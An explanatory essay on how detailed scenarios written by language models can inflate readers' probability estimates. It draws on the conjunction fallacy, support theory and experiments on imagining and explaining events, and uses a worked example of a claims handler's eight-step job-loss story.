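# How vivid scenarios written by language models distort users' sense of probability

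## What does probability theory say about a detailed story of the future?

People often judge an event more likely after they read, imagine or explain a detailed story in which it happens. Psychologists have studied this tendency since the 1970s, mostly with stories they wrote themselves. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write such stories for anyone who asks, in seconds and at almost no cost.

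Journalists regularly ask chatbots for detailed stories of the future. The London Economic, a British news site, asked ChatGPT when World War Three would begin. The chatbot would not give a date, but it described five ways the war could begin. In one, a jet strays into the wrong airspace, a warning escalates to a missile, and panic follows over Article 5, NATO's clause on collective defence. In *I Asked ChatGPT To Predict When the Next Market Crash Will Be*, from the personal-finance site GOBankingRates, the chatbot named no clear trigger or date and talked about "windows of vulnerability" instead. The title of LADbible's *AI predicts when WW3 will break out* (2026) implies a date, but the site's summary of the article mentions only an assessment of how worried people in Britain should be.

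ChatGPT gave The London Economic a scenario, a connected account of how events might unfold, without claiming that they will. It did not give a forecast, which is a claim about how likely a defined event is by a defined date. Climate scientists draw the same distinction. The *Annex I Glossary* of the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines a scenario as a plausible description of the future built on consistent assumptions, and adds that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, by Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), includes an example of a forecasting question, which is whether Bashar al-Assad would lose Syria's presidency by the end of 2016. Anyone could check the answer on the last day of that year.

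After reading a scenario, a reader can estimate how likely it is. A person's judged probability is the likelihood they assign to an event, either as a figure or as a mark on a rating scale. Probability theory cannot determine what that likelihood should be, but it does limit which judged probabilities are consistent with one another.

### The conjunction rule

"A and B" can never be more probable than A alone. This is the conjunction rule, the limit that matters most for stories. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the classic psychological study of how people break the rule, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) call it perhaps the simplest law of probability.

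"A and B" cannot be more probable than A alone, because every case in which both happen is also a case in which A happens. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* illustrates this by counting people. If 2,000 out of 100,000 people play jazz, the number who play jazz and are also accountants may be 50 or 1,500, but it cannot exceed 2,000.

The same thing in symbols, where the vertical bar means "given":

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

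The probability of "A and B" is P(A) multiplied by P(B | A), so it can't be higher than P(A), because no probability exceeds 1. A and B don't have to be independent, and the rule holds even when A causes B or makes it nearly certain. The rule also doesn't depend on anyone knowing the true probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman point out that people with different knowledge may reasonably give the same event different probabilities, but the rule still applies to each person's own numbers. Someone who gives "A and B" a higher probability than A has committed the conjunction fallacy.

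### Eight steps at 80%

Suppose a claims handler at an insurance company asks a chatbot how she might lose her job, and it answers with an eight-step story that gives a date for each step. She reads it carefully and judges each step 80% likely, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | What happens | Chance, given all earlier steps | Chance that the story has held so far |
|---|---|---|---|
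| 1 | In February her employer buys claims-handling software | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | A trial in one office goes well in April | 80% | 64% |
| 3 | The board orders cost cuts in June | 80% | 51% |
| 4 | The company stops hiring in July | 80% | 41% |
| 5 | By September the software settles all simple claims | 80% | 33% |
| 6 | Two claims teams merge in November | 80% | 26% |
| 7 | The company announces redundancies in January | 80% | 21% |
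| 8 | Her name is on the list in March | 80% | 17% |

The last figure, 0.168, is the product of eight probabilities of 0.8. Even though each step is likely, the story is about five times as likely to go wrong somewhere as to come true in full.

It probably doesn't feel that way to her. The story is vivid, meaning it has concrete, sensory or personal details, such as her office and her name, that make the events easy to picture. It is also causally coherent, meaning each event seems to bring about the next. Neither quality is part of the multiplication, except where a real causal link makes a later step more likely given an earlier one, and the 80% already includes that.

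Each 80% figure has to be conditional on the earlier events in the story. The chance that this company announces redundancies might be 10% in an ordinary January, but it is far higher after new software, cost cuts, a hiring freeze and a merger of teams, so row seven uses 80%. Using the ordinary 10% there would wrongly lower the probability of the whole story from 17% to 2%. Ignoring earlier events can also make a step seem too likely. A December pay rise, for example, might be likely in most years but unlikely after a hiring freeze.

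In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and multiplied these to get about 2%. Trump passed the first four. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance at 74%. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that Silver had probably pictured the Trump of 2015 at every stage, instead of a candidate who had already passed the earlier ones. He called the wider pattern the Multiple-Stage Fallacy. He added that people forget there may be other routes to the same outcome, and that they tend to assign middling probabilities, so a sceptic can push the estimate for anything towards zero by listing enough stages.

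Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) Yudkowsky had singled out as especially bad, replied that his figures were conditional. He had left out other routes because he thought them much less likely, and he wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. Kaufman seems right about the method. The multiplication rule is a theorem, and one surprising nomination cannot prove that 2% was a foolish starting estimate. Yudkowsky allows that a low starting estimate might not have been crazy. But the warning about inputs still holds, because small changes in them change the product a lot. Eight steps at 90% give 43%, and eight at 95% give 66%. Someone who lowers every step a little out of modesty therefore ends up with a very overconfident answer.

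### The story, its outcome and its steps

The claims handler can easily confuse three probabilities. Each step has a probability of 80%, given that the earlier steps have happened. The exact story has a probability of 17%. The third is the probability that she loses her job by March, in whatever way, which is presumably what she wanted to know.

Her chance of losing the job has to be at least 17%, because the story is one way of losing it. How much higher it is depends on the other ways, and the chatbot's story gives no information about those. A rival might buy the company, the office might move to another city, or the software might fail and the board might cut staff anyway. If all these other possibilities together come to 13%, her chance of losing the job is 30%.

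A scenario looks too likely when readers mistake the probability of one step, given the steps before it, for the probability of the whole story. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that when a story supplies a cause, people find it more natural to judge how likely the effect is given the cause than how likely the two are together. In their account, the higher conditional probability acts as an anchor and raises the estimate for the pair, but people do not deliberately swap the questions.

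Careful people are prone to the opposite error of dismissing an outcome because a detailed story about it is improbable. Nearly every detailed story will fail to happen exactly as told, including those whose endings come true. In ten tosses of a fair coin, the exact sequence heads, tails, heads, heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, heads, heads has a probability of 1 in 1,024, about 0.1%. The probability of getting at least three heads is 968 in 1,024, or 94.5%. The sequence illustrates a near-certain outcome, but it will almost certainly not occur. Real events are less tidy, but the same arithmetic applies. If an economy has forty separate routes into recession over some period, no two of which can happen together, and each has a probability of 2%, then a recession is 80% likely, even though any one account of it is 98% likely to be wrong.

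The Alignment Forum entry *burdensome details* says that each added detail needs evidence of its own, while "all the details you make no claim about can be summed over". The probability of a bare outcome therefore includes every route that leads to it. A story's probability includes only the routes that match all its details, so adding a detail can lower that probability but never raise it.

This also makes some outcomes look more likely than others that are equally probable. The claims handler has a 70% chance of keeping her job, but that chance is divided among several possible stories. The software contract may fall through in February, the trial may fail, or there may be redundancies that don't include her. Tversky and Kahneman warn that judging probability by imagining scenarios favours an outcome that one chain of likely steps produces, such as a plan succeeding, over an equally probable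 outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as a plan failing.

### Base rates and calibration

An estimate of the outcome's probability has to start from something other than the story, usually a base rate, which is how often events of the same kind have happened in comparable cases. Mellers and colleagues give examples for the United States, where the yearly risk of death is about 1 in 3.5 million from terrorist attacks and 1 in 8 million from floods.

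People's probability estimates can be far from base rates even when money is involved. Since 1989 the economist Robert Shiller has asked investors to estimate the probability of a one-day crash on the scale of 1929 or 1987 in the next six months. Kim (2016) reports in *Crash Beliefs from Investor Surveys* that the average answer between 1989 and 2015 was 19% and the median 10%, while market history from 1929 to 1988 implies 1.7%. That base rate is uncertain because it rests on only about two of the 120 half-years in the period, so an investor could defend a somewhat higher figure. A tenfold gap that persists across a quarter of a century of surveys is harder to defend. In a later paper, *Emotions and Subjective Crash Beliefs*, Goetzmann, Kim and Shiller link the part of these estimates that fundamentals do not explain to strong negative emotion.

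The crash figures show how a base rate can be used to check a persuasive story. If a chatbot writes an eight-step account of a crash within six months, and a reader finds each step 80% likely given the last, the reader has accepted a probability of at least 17% for the crash, ten times the historical rate of 1.7%. To match the historical rate, the steps would have to average about 60% if this were the only route to a crash, and about 45% if it were one of ten equally likely routes. A reader may hardly notice the difference between a step that is 80% likely and one that is 45% likely, but over eight steps it changes the probability of the whole story a hundredfold.

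Many events that people ask chatbots about have no obvious base rate, and some thinkers have doubted that a one-off event has a probability at all. Mellers and colleagues mention John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes among the doubters. Researchers can still test forecasts of such events by looking at many of them together. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster says "70%" about fifty different events and thirty-five of them happen, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. If only twenty-five happen, the forecaster is overconfident. A single event can't show which is true, since a 70% forecast leaves room for the event not to happen. But thousands of volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, the forecasting tournament team that Mellers and Tetlock worked on, gave probabilities for more than 500 one-off events, which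 is enough to check calibration. Researchers can also use a scoring rule to condense a record like this into a single accuracy score.

### What a language model adds

A language model generates text one word or word-piece at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. The model learns this distribution from existing writing, and further training shifts it towards responses people rate highly. Both kinds of training favour continuations that fit the text so far, and neither directly measures how often the described events happen in the world.

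Researchers have long known that text misrepresents how often things happen, because people seldom write down what is obvious. They call this reporting bias. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) gives the example of breathing, which people do constantly but rarely mention in writing. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, cite a finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers rarely mention that a banana is yellow. They conclude that the probability a model gives to a sentence is a poor guide to the probability of the event it describes. Human ratings add a different bias. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reviews earlier research that found that raters prefer familiar content, which narrows what trained models write.

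Asking for a scenario widens the gap further because the request fixes the ending in advance. If someone asks how a war might start, a competent model will write a text in which one starts, whether the chance of war is 40% or 0.4%.

It can still be rational to change one's mind after reading such a text. The claims handler may learn from the story that insurers are buying this software, or notice a threat she had overlooked, and either could be a good reason to raise her estimate. The worry is inflation of judged probability, in which the story raises people's estimates more than its information warrants.

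## Why can a detailed story seem more likely than one of its parts?

In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman tested whether a story could distort the estimates of people who forecast for a living. They questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. Invasion plus suspension can't be more likely than suspension, but its average estimate was 0.47%, against 0.14% for suspension alone. (These averages are geometric means, which stop a few very high answers from dominating.)

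The pattern was the same for oil. The average estimated probability of a 30% fall in American oil consumption was 0.22%, but it was 0.36% when the question added a dramatic rise in oil prices. Three months earlier, 245 students at the University of British Columbia had answered similar questions. Half of them read about a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and put its probability at 2.2% on average. The others read about a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood, and put the probability at 3.1%, even though California is only one part of North America and earthquakes are only one cause of floods.

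Each person saw only one version of a question. As *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, the first group can't have taken "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion", because they hadn't read about an invasion. But seeing only one version also means that no single forecaster broke the conjunction rule. The question about Poland may have reminded people of a route to suspension that the first group missed, so part of the gap may exist because the first group's estimates were too low. The two averages are inconsistent, but the experiment doesn't show which was further off.

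### Resemblance and cause

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people often judge a probability by an impression that comes more easily, such as how closely a case resembles a type, which they called representativeness. Their best-known test of this uses a sketch of an imaginary woman named Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a student of philosophy, she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants judged how likely several statements about her present life were. One was that she works as a bank teller, and another was that she works as a bank teller and is also an active feminist.

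Most people thought the woman described to them was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The researchers then tried to make this harder to miss, in what they called "a series of increasingly desperate manipulations".

| Task | Participants | Share who committed the fallacy |
|---|---|---|
| Rank eight statements about Linda | 88 undergraduates | 89% |
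| Choose the more probable of the two statements | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate each of the two on a nine-point scale | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| The same, with "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Choose which of the two to bet on, for $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate each of the two on a nine-point scale | 64 graduate students with statistics courses | 36% |

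Training helped only when the overlap between the two statements was obvious. On the ranking task, where the overlap was easier to miss, 85% of doctoral students in decision science committed the fallacy. Expertise in the subject didn't prevent the error either. When 103 hospital physicians judged patients' likely symptoms, an average of 91% ranked the combination of an unusual symptom and a typical one as more likely than the unusual symptom alone.

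When the researchers left out the sketch of Linda and called her only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone ranked the statements correctly. The sketch fits a feminist far better than a bank teller, so "feminist bank teller" matches it better than "bank teller" alone. When 58 students read an argument for each answer, 65% preferred the one based on resemblance to the one that explained the logic.

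The other mechanism, a plausible causal link, matters more for stories about the future, in which one event usually brings about the next. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students about Mr F., a man picked at random from a health survey. Of these, 58% thought it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. A new group read a version in which a different man, Mr G., was over 55, so age no longer helped to explain the heart attack. Only 29% of them made the error, although each half of the statement was as likely as before.

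Adding a motive to a story can make it seem more likely, just as adding a cause can. In another experiment, 171 students read about John P., a mild-mannered importer with a smuggling conviction, and ranked the possible findings of a police investigation into him by likelihood. Half the students had a list that included his killing an employee, and 23% of them ranked this above his being a drug addict. The other half had a list that included his killing an employee to stop him talking to the police, and 50% of them ranked this above drug addiction. The longer statement must be less likely, because it excludes killings for revenge or in self-defence. The researchers found that a motive has this effect when it explains the act well, seems fairly likely in itself and doesn't come to mind unprompted.

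The chatbot's story about the claims handler has causes like this at nearly every step. A merger of two teams seems likely enough and explains the redundancies that follow. She might never have thought of the merger herself.

One result supports Tversky and Kahneman's view that people anchor on the probability of the effect given the cause but don't simply report it. In a version of the heart-attack problem that asked for percentages, students who committed the fallacy estimated that 45% of the men in the survey were over 55 and had had a heart attack. A separate group estimated that 59% of the men over 55 had had one. If the first group had just estimated the risk among men over 55, the two figures should have been similar.

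Tversky and Kahneman designed these problems to produce errors, and they warned that the percentages don't show how common such errors are in daily life. They saw the fallacy as a symptom of a wider tendency to overestimate the probability of events that fit a type or come easily to mind. On that view, a story can inflate a reader's estimate even if the reader never visibly breaks the conjunction rule.

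### Unpacking an event

Adding a cause to a description limits it to one way the event could happen. But a description can become more detailed without covering fewer cases if it lists the possible causes. "Death from an accident" and "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" refer to the same event, yet people tend to judge the second more probable. Psychologists use the term "unpacking" for replacing a general description with a list of specific possibilities.

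Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain the effect by proposing that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, and not to the events themselves. In their theory, the judged probability of a description H, as against its alternative A, is

judged P(H, A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

Here s(H) is the support for a hypothesis H, meaning the strength of the evidence a person can call to mind for it. Unpacking H into a list of specific cases tends to raise s(H), because the list brings more to mind than a general heading does.

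Suppose the claims handler's support for the possibility that she loses her job is 2 on an arbitrary scale, and her support for the possibility that she keeps it is 8. She then judges the probability of losing it to be 2/10, or 20%. If someone lists ways she could lose it, such as new software, a takeover or an office move, and support for losing it rises to 3.5, her estimate becomes 3.5/11.5, or 30%, although nothing about her employer has changed. If she also lists ways she could keep the job, and support for keeping it rises from 8 to 12, her estimate falls to 23%.

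Memory is part of the explanation, because a narrower description can bring more examples to mind. Tversky and Kahneman gave students a minute to list seven-letter words, and on average they found 6.4 that end in "-ing" but only 2.9 with "n" in sixth place. Every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has "n" in sixth place, so any answer to the first task would also have counted for the second. Other students estimated how many such words four pages of a novel would contain, and their median answers were 13.4 for "-ing" and 4.7 for the broader class.

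Doctors show the effect too. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of them estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. All knew their figures had to add up to 100%. The first group gave "none of the above" 50%, while the second gave the same set of possibilities 69% in total. The second group's estimate for gastroenteritis was 16%, about half the first group's 31%. Appendicitis is a textbook cause of such pain, so the doctors would already have known about it, but they gave it more weight when they saw it listed.

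Detail seems to raise estimates more than being the subject of the question does. Redelmeier and colleagues had separate groups of physicians each judge the probability of one of four possible outcomes for a heart patient, and the average estimates added up to 164%. When two groups of students judged the only two possibilities, survival and death in hospital, the averages added up to 99%. If people just overestimated whatever a researcher asked about, that second total should also have been well above 100%. Later experimenters found that unpacking an event into untypical examples can lower estimates, presumably because people then think of the event as odd.

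A scenario partly unpacks one side of a question. It describes one route to the outcome and leaves everything that could prevent the outcome unspecified. In the formula, s(H) goes up and s(A) stays the same. Redelmeier and colleagues suggest that doctors unpack the alternatives as well, so that they compare possibilities described in similar detail.

### Did people misunderstand the question?

The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig thought many participants had given sensible answers that researchers misread. In ordinary speech, "probable" can mean plausible, or well supported by the evidence, and in that sense "feminist bank teller" fits the sketch better than "bank teller" does. Gigerenzer also pointed out that some statisticians apply probability only to repeated events, so for them a judgment about one woman can't violate its rules.

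A dice experiment addresses much of this. Tversky and Kahneman offered students $25 if a sequence of their choice came up during 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. The problem never mentioned probability, and die rolls are highly repeatable events. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red. The longer sequence is the shorter one with a green in front, so whenever it won, the shorter one would have won too.

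Gigerenzer proposed that many such errors would shrink or vanish if researchers asked about numbers of people. In Tversky and Kahneman's earlier heart-attack survey, 65% of students gave inconsistent percentages. When students were asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% gave inconsistent answers, and the rate fell to 11% among those who first estimated how many of the men were over 55. Hertwig and Gigerenzer later asked about 200 women like Linda, and the error disappeared, but their participants answered both questions and could notice the overlap. When Kahneman and Tversky put the questions to separate groups in 1996, the error appeared even with numbers of people.

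Hertwig attributed the effect to the word "and". An invitation to "friends and colleagues" goes to everyone in either group, and some people may have read "bank tellers and active feminists" in the same way. He asked students in Munich to estimate how many of 1,000 women like Linda fit each description. On average they expected 132 bank tellers and 337 "bank tellers and active feminists", but only 125 "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", so the effect disappeared with the clearer wording.

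Kahneman and Hertwig then agreed to run experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. They settled on the phrase "bank tellers and are feminists", which is clumsy but hard to read as "bank tellers or feminists". Hertwig predicted that this wording would remove the effect, and Kahneman predicted that it would not. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports three experiments in which each participant estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one of the descriptions. The experiments varied the number of unrelated "filler" descriptions, such as "high school teachers", that participants judged at the same time.

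Twenty years later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues preregistered a repeat of the test and ran it online with 1,032 people and no fillers (*Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, 2021). The table shows the average estimates from all four experiments.

| Experiment | Fillers | Bank tellers | "Bank tellers and feminists" | "Bank tellers and are feminists" |
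|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001, first | 1 | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2001, second | 0 | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 2001, third | 5 | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| 2021 | 0 | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

The first and third experiments came out as Kahneman predicted, and the second as Hertwig predicted. Kahneman called the second result a complete surprise and suggested that people read a question more carefully when it stands alone. Hertwig noticed that the fillers in the third experiment had lowered the estimate for bank tellers but barely changed the estimate for "and are", so researchers might be able to create or remove the effect by choosing different fillers.

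The 2021 study had no fillers. Under that condition, the clearer wording had removed the effect in 2001, but in 2021 the effect appeared with both wordings and was about equally large. The 2021 sample was also more than twice as big. So the ambiguity of "and" probably doesn't explain the Linda effect, and Kahneman's idea about careful reading looks doubtful as well.

Both teams also used a sketch of James, a rebellious dropout from a bohemian family, and asked about Republicans and artists. In 2001 the sketch produced the effect in some experiments but not in others. In 2021 it did not produce the effect, with average estimates of 18.4 for Republicans and about 15 for each combination. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that the sketch of James was less convincing than Linda's. Their participants thought that 58 of 100 people like Linda were feminists, but that only 36 of 100 people like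 James were artists. The researchers offered this explanation after seeing the results, but it is consistent with earlier findings that the error is most common when a likely detail is added to an unlikely event.

### Rival explanations

Even if most people understood the question, resemblance may not explain their answers. The main rival accounts differ in what they predict when a story gets longer.

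Katya Tentori, Vincenzo Crupi and their colleagues argue that people respond to confirmation, which is how much the evidence raises the probability of the added detail. The sketch of Linda makes it much more likely that she is a feminist, but it doesn't affect the chance that she owns an umbrella, which is almost certain anyway. People should therefore rate "a bank teller and a feminist" as more likely than "a bank teller", but not make the same mistake with "a bank teller who owns an umbrella". If this is right, a story seems more likely with each added step that the earlier steps support, but not with steps that are likely regardless of them.

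Fintan Costello and Paul Watts think that people follow the rules of probability but work from unreliable memories. In their model, someone estimates a probability by counting remembered cases and misreads each case with a small probability d. The average estimate for an event of probability P is then

(1 − 2d) × P + d

With d at 10%, the claims handler's eight-step story, which has a probability of 17%, would get an average estimate of about 23%, and a story with a probability of 1% would get about 11%. Average estimates still fall as the story grows, but never below 10%, so very unlikely stories are overestimated the most in relative terms. In individual answers, the longer story will sometimes get the higher estimate by chance, especially when the extra step is nearly certain given the rest. It will get the higher average only if estimates of combined events are noisier than estimates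 of single ones, as Costello and Watts assume.

The Bayesian sampler, a model by Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater, gives similar averages for a different reason. In this model, people imagine a few cases and then move their answer towards 50%, because a small sample can mislead. If someone imagines five futures and the story comes true in none of them, a standard correction, which adds one success and one failure, gives 1 in 7, or 14%. After 20 imagined futures without a success, it gives 1 in 22, or about 5%. If long stories are harder to imagine, people will sample fewer cases of them and their estimates will stay too close to 50%, though more time to think should help.

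A fourth group of models uses the mathematics of quantum theory, though *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (Tull and Ozawa, 2026) explains that they do not assume quantum physics matters in the brain. They use the mathematics to describe how answering one question can change a person's state of mind before the next. Polarising filters have a similar effect on light. Two filters at right angles block all light, but if a third filter is placed between them at 45 degrees, a quarter of the light that passed the first filter gets through the last. In the simplest of these models, "feminist" acts as the middle filter, so first thinking of Linda as a feminist makes it easier to accept that she might be a feminist who works in a bank.

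By the same arithmetic, 73% of the light gets through when there are seven filters between the outer two, each turned 11.25 degrees from the last. Under this model, a story that approaches an unlikely ending in eight small steps could therefore seem far more probable than the ending alone, and the order of telling would matter a great deal. However, Tull and Ozawa prove that a classical model can reproduce any data from a sequence of decisions if it also lets each answer change the state of mind. The conjunction fallacy therefore does not prove that human judgment needs quantum mathematics.

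The classic experiments don't settle whether confirmation or random error explains the effect. In the Mr F. and Mr G. experiment, moving the age to a different man removes the support it gives to the heart attack, which fits the confirmation account. But it also makes the combined event much less likely than the heart attack alone, so random errors would less often make the combined event seem more likely. Longer stories would make a better test. Researchers could compare a story padded with almost certain but irrelevant details with one in which each new detail follows from the last. If the confirmation account is right, only the connected details should raise estimates.

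### From single sentences to scenarios

The question about the Californian flood avoids most of these objections. In it, an earthquake causes the flood, so nobody can read it as "an earthquake or a flood", and people answered in percentages. It also resembles reading a chatbot's story, which people usually see without a bare statement of its outcome beside it. Tversky and Kahneman similarly say that questioning separate groups may give a more realistic view of everyday reasoning.

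Hertwig distrusts comparisons between separate groups. He cites work by the psychologist Michael Birnbaum in which people who rated how large 9 is gave it a higher average rating than a separate group gave 221. People seem to compare 9 with other small numbers and 221 with hundreds. This is a serious problem for ratings such as "very likely", which each reader can interpret differently, but a smaller one for percentages, since 3% should mean the same to both groups.

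The effect on forecasts was modest in absolute terms. Mentioning the earthquake added less than one percentage point to the estimate for the flood, and mentioning Poland added a third of a point to the estimate for a diplomatic break. In relative terms, the estimates rose by about 40% and more than threefold, which could matter to anyone planning for rare disasters. But each scenario was a single sentence, and the rival accounts disagree about how adding more steps would change the estimates. Participants also only had to read the sentence and give a number, without being asked to picture the flood or explain how it might happen.

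## Does imagining or explaining an event make people believe it more?

Readers of a scenario often picture the events and work out how one led to the next. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested whether picturing an event changes what people expect. Before the 1976 American presidential election, he asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning then rated a Carter victory as more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did.

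Imagining a result taught the students nothing new about the campaign, so the two groups should have given similar answers. But because both groups imagined a result, the gap doesn't show which group's expectations changed. Imagining a Carter win may have raised students' estimates of his chances, imagining a Ford win may have lowered them, or both may have happened.

In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl game, but their predictions of its record were no different. In both experiments, Carroll also asked some students to explain the event they had imagined, which had no further effect.

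Other psychologists had already found that explaining an event could raise estimates of its likelihood. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes a 1977 experiment by Lee Ross and colleagues in which people read psychiatric patients' case histories, then explained why a patient might later do something such as commit suicide or contribute to the Peace Corps. They knew the event was hypothetical but still judged it more likely afterwards. In later experiments, people who explained why they might succeed at solving anagrams came to expect success more. People who explained why a theory about social behaviour might be true remained more confident in it a week later.

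The order of explanations can matter too. *Inflation of Conditional Predictions* (Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork, 2006) cites a study by Stephen Hoch in which people listed reasons why an event might happen and reasons why it might not. Whichever side they thought about first had more influence on their estimates. By the same pattern, someone who asks a chatbot how a war might start, and only later considers what might prevent it, would tend to think war more likely than if they had considered the two in the opposite order.

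### When imagining changes the event itself

Imagining an event can also affect what people do. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 1985) summarises experiments that Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter published in 1982. People who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. In the best-known experiment, some homeowners in Arizona heard about the benefits of cable television, and others imagined enjoying them. When they later had the chance to subscribe, about 47% of those who had imagined the benefits did so, compared with about 20% of those who had heard about them.

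When people imagine their own actions, they may form an intention to act, and a higher probability estimate can then be accurate. A homeowner who imagined having cable television and then gave a higher probability of subscribing would have been right to do so. The same may be true of Craig Anderson's experiment, in which people who more often imagined giving blood thought they were more likely to give it. Elections, illnesses and other people's football games are better tests of whether imagining an event inflates probability estimates, because imagining them doesn't make them happen.

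Hirt and Markman call the effect of explaining robust, and studies of elections, sport, patients and people's own performance support them. But most of these studies repeat an earlier one's idea with a new event, task and scale. This variety makes it unlikely that the whole effect was a quirk of the Carter election, but it also makes the size of the effect hard to estimate. The early experiments also came decades before psychologists began to register their analyses in advance, so readers can't tell how many other measures the researchers tried. Carroll's null result for the season record suggests that the choice of measure can matter. More recent experiments have found the effect again, but only for some kinds of event.

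### Ease of imagining

Carroll explained his results with the availability heuristic, Tversky and Kahneman's idea that people judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. Someone who has just pictured Carter winning can easily picture it again, and may take that ease as a sign that he is likely to win.

Sherman and colleagues reasoned that if ease of imagining an event raises estimates of its likelihood, then trying and failing to imagine it should lower them. They told students about a disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some read about symptoms that are easy to picture, such as headaches and muscle aches, and others about symptoms that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Compared with students who only read about the symptoms, those who imagined having the easy ones thought they were more likely to catch the disease, and those who tried to imagine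 the hard ones thought they were less likely to catch it.

People also seem to give a rare possibility more weight when they can easily imagine examples of it. In the two experiments in *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors read about a murder in which the defendant's DNA matched the evidence. They took the defendant's claim that the match was a coincidence more seriously when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match.

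These results suggest that describing an event could make it seem more or less likely, depending on how easy it is to picture. If a language model describes an obscure financial mechanism in technical terms, readers might end up less worried than before, because they tried to picture it and couldn't. The same mechanism is easy to picture if the model describes a morning when cash machines stop working.

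### Assuming that the event is true

Derek Koehler proposed a different explanation in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). He argued that people cannot explain or imagine an event without temporarily assuming that it is true. They then check how well the assumption accounts for the evidence they have. While they do this, they see the problem differently, look for different information and weigh it differently, so the event comes to seem more credible and the alternatives less so. On this view, any task that makes someone treat a hypothesis as true should raise their confidence in it.

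Suppose the claims handler imagines that she has lost her job by March. She remembers that her manager cancelled their last two meetings, and the cancellations now look like a warning. She doesn't consider that her manager might have been just as likely to cancel if her job were safe.

The two explanations are hard to tell apart. Hirt and Markman point out that both predict that, at the moment of judgment, evidence for the explained event comes to mind easily and evidence for the alternatives doesn't. Both can also explain Carroll's finding that explaining an event had no effect beyond that of imagining it. On Koehler's account, imagining and explaining both require people to assume that the event happened. On the other account, students who had pictured a victory found it easy to picture again, whether or not they had explained it.

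The disease experiment supports the explanation based on ease of imagining. The students who struggled to imagine an inflamed liver were presumably treating the illness as real while they tried, yet their probability estimates fell. Koehler could reply that they assumed they had the illness and found that this fitted badly with how they felt. That seems fair, but it means giving up the stronger claim that assuming an event is enough to raise confidence in it.

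The experiments by Koriat and colleagues, which didn't ask anyone to imagine or explain anything, favour fit as the explanation. In the first, 30 Hebrew-speaking students saw 45 word pairs. For each pair, they estimated how many people would respond to the first word with the second if asked to say whatever came to mind first. The correct answers came from published norms.

| Strength of the association | People who actually give the second word | Average estimate |
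|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 8% |
| Weak | 4% | 62% |
| Strong | 24% | 79% |

Across all pairs, the students estimated 49.6% when the correct figure was 9.4%. Every student overestimated on average, and the group as a whole overestimated on all 45 pairs. Koriat and colleagues think that seeing an outcome draws attention to the aspects of the starting point that fit it. Someone who sees "lamp" and "genie" together thinks of Aladdin at once, although few people who saw only "lamp" would say "genie".

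Readers of a chatbot's scenario are in much the same position. The scenario says that two claims teams merge and that redundancies follow, and the reader judges how likely the second event is given the first. The claims handler's eight figures of 80% were all judgments of this kind, and she might have given lower ones if the story had not already named the next step. Word associations are very different from company decisions, so there is no reason to expect a fivefold error in both. But the experiment gives reason to doubt people's estimates for single steps, as well as the way they combine them.

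### Imagining the same event again

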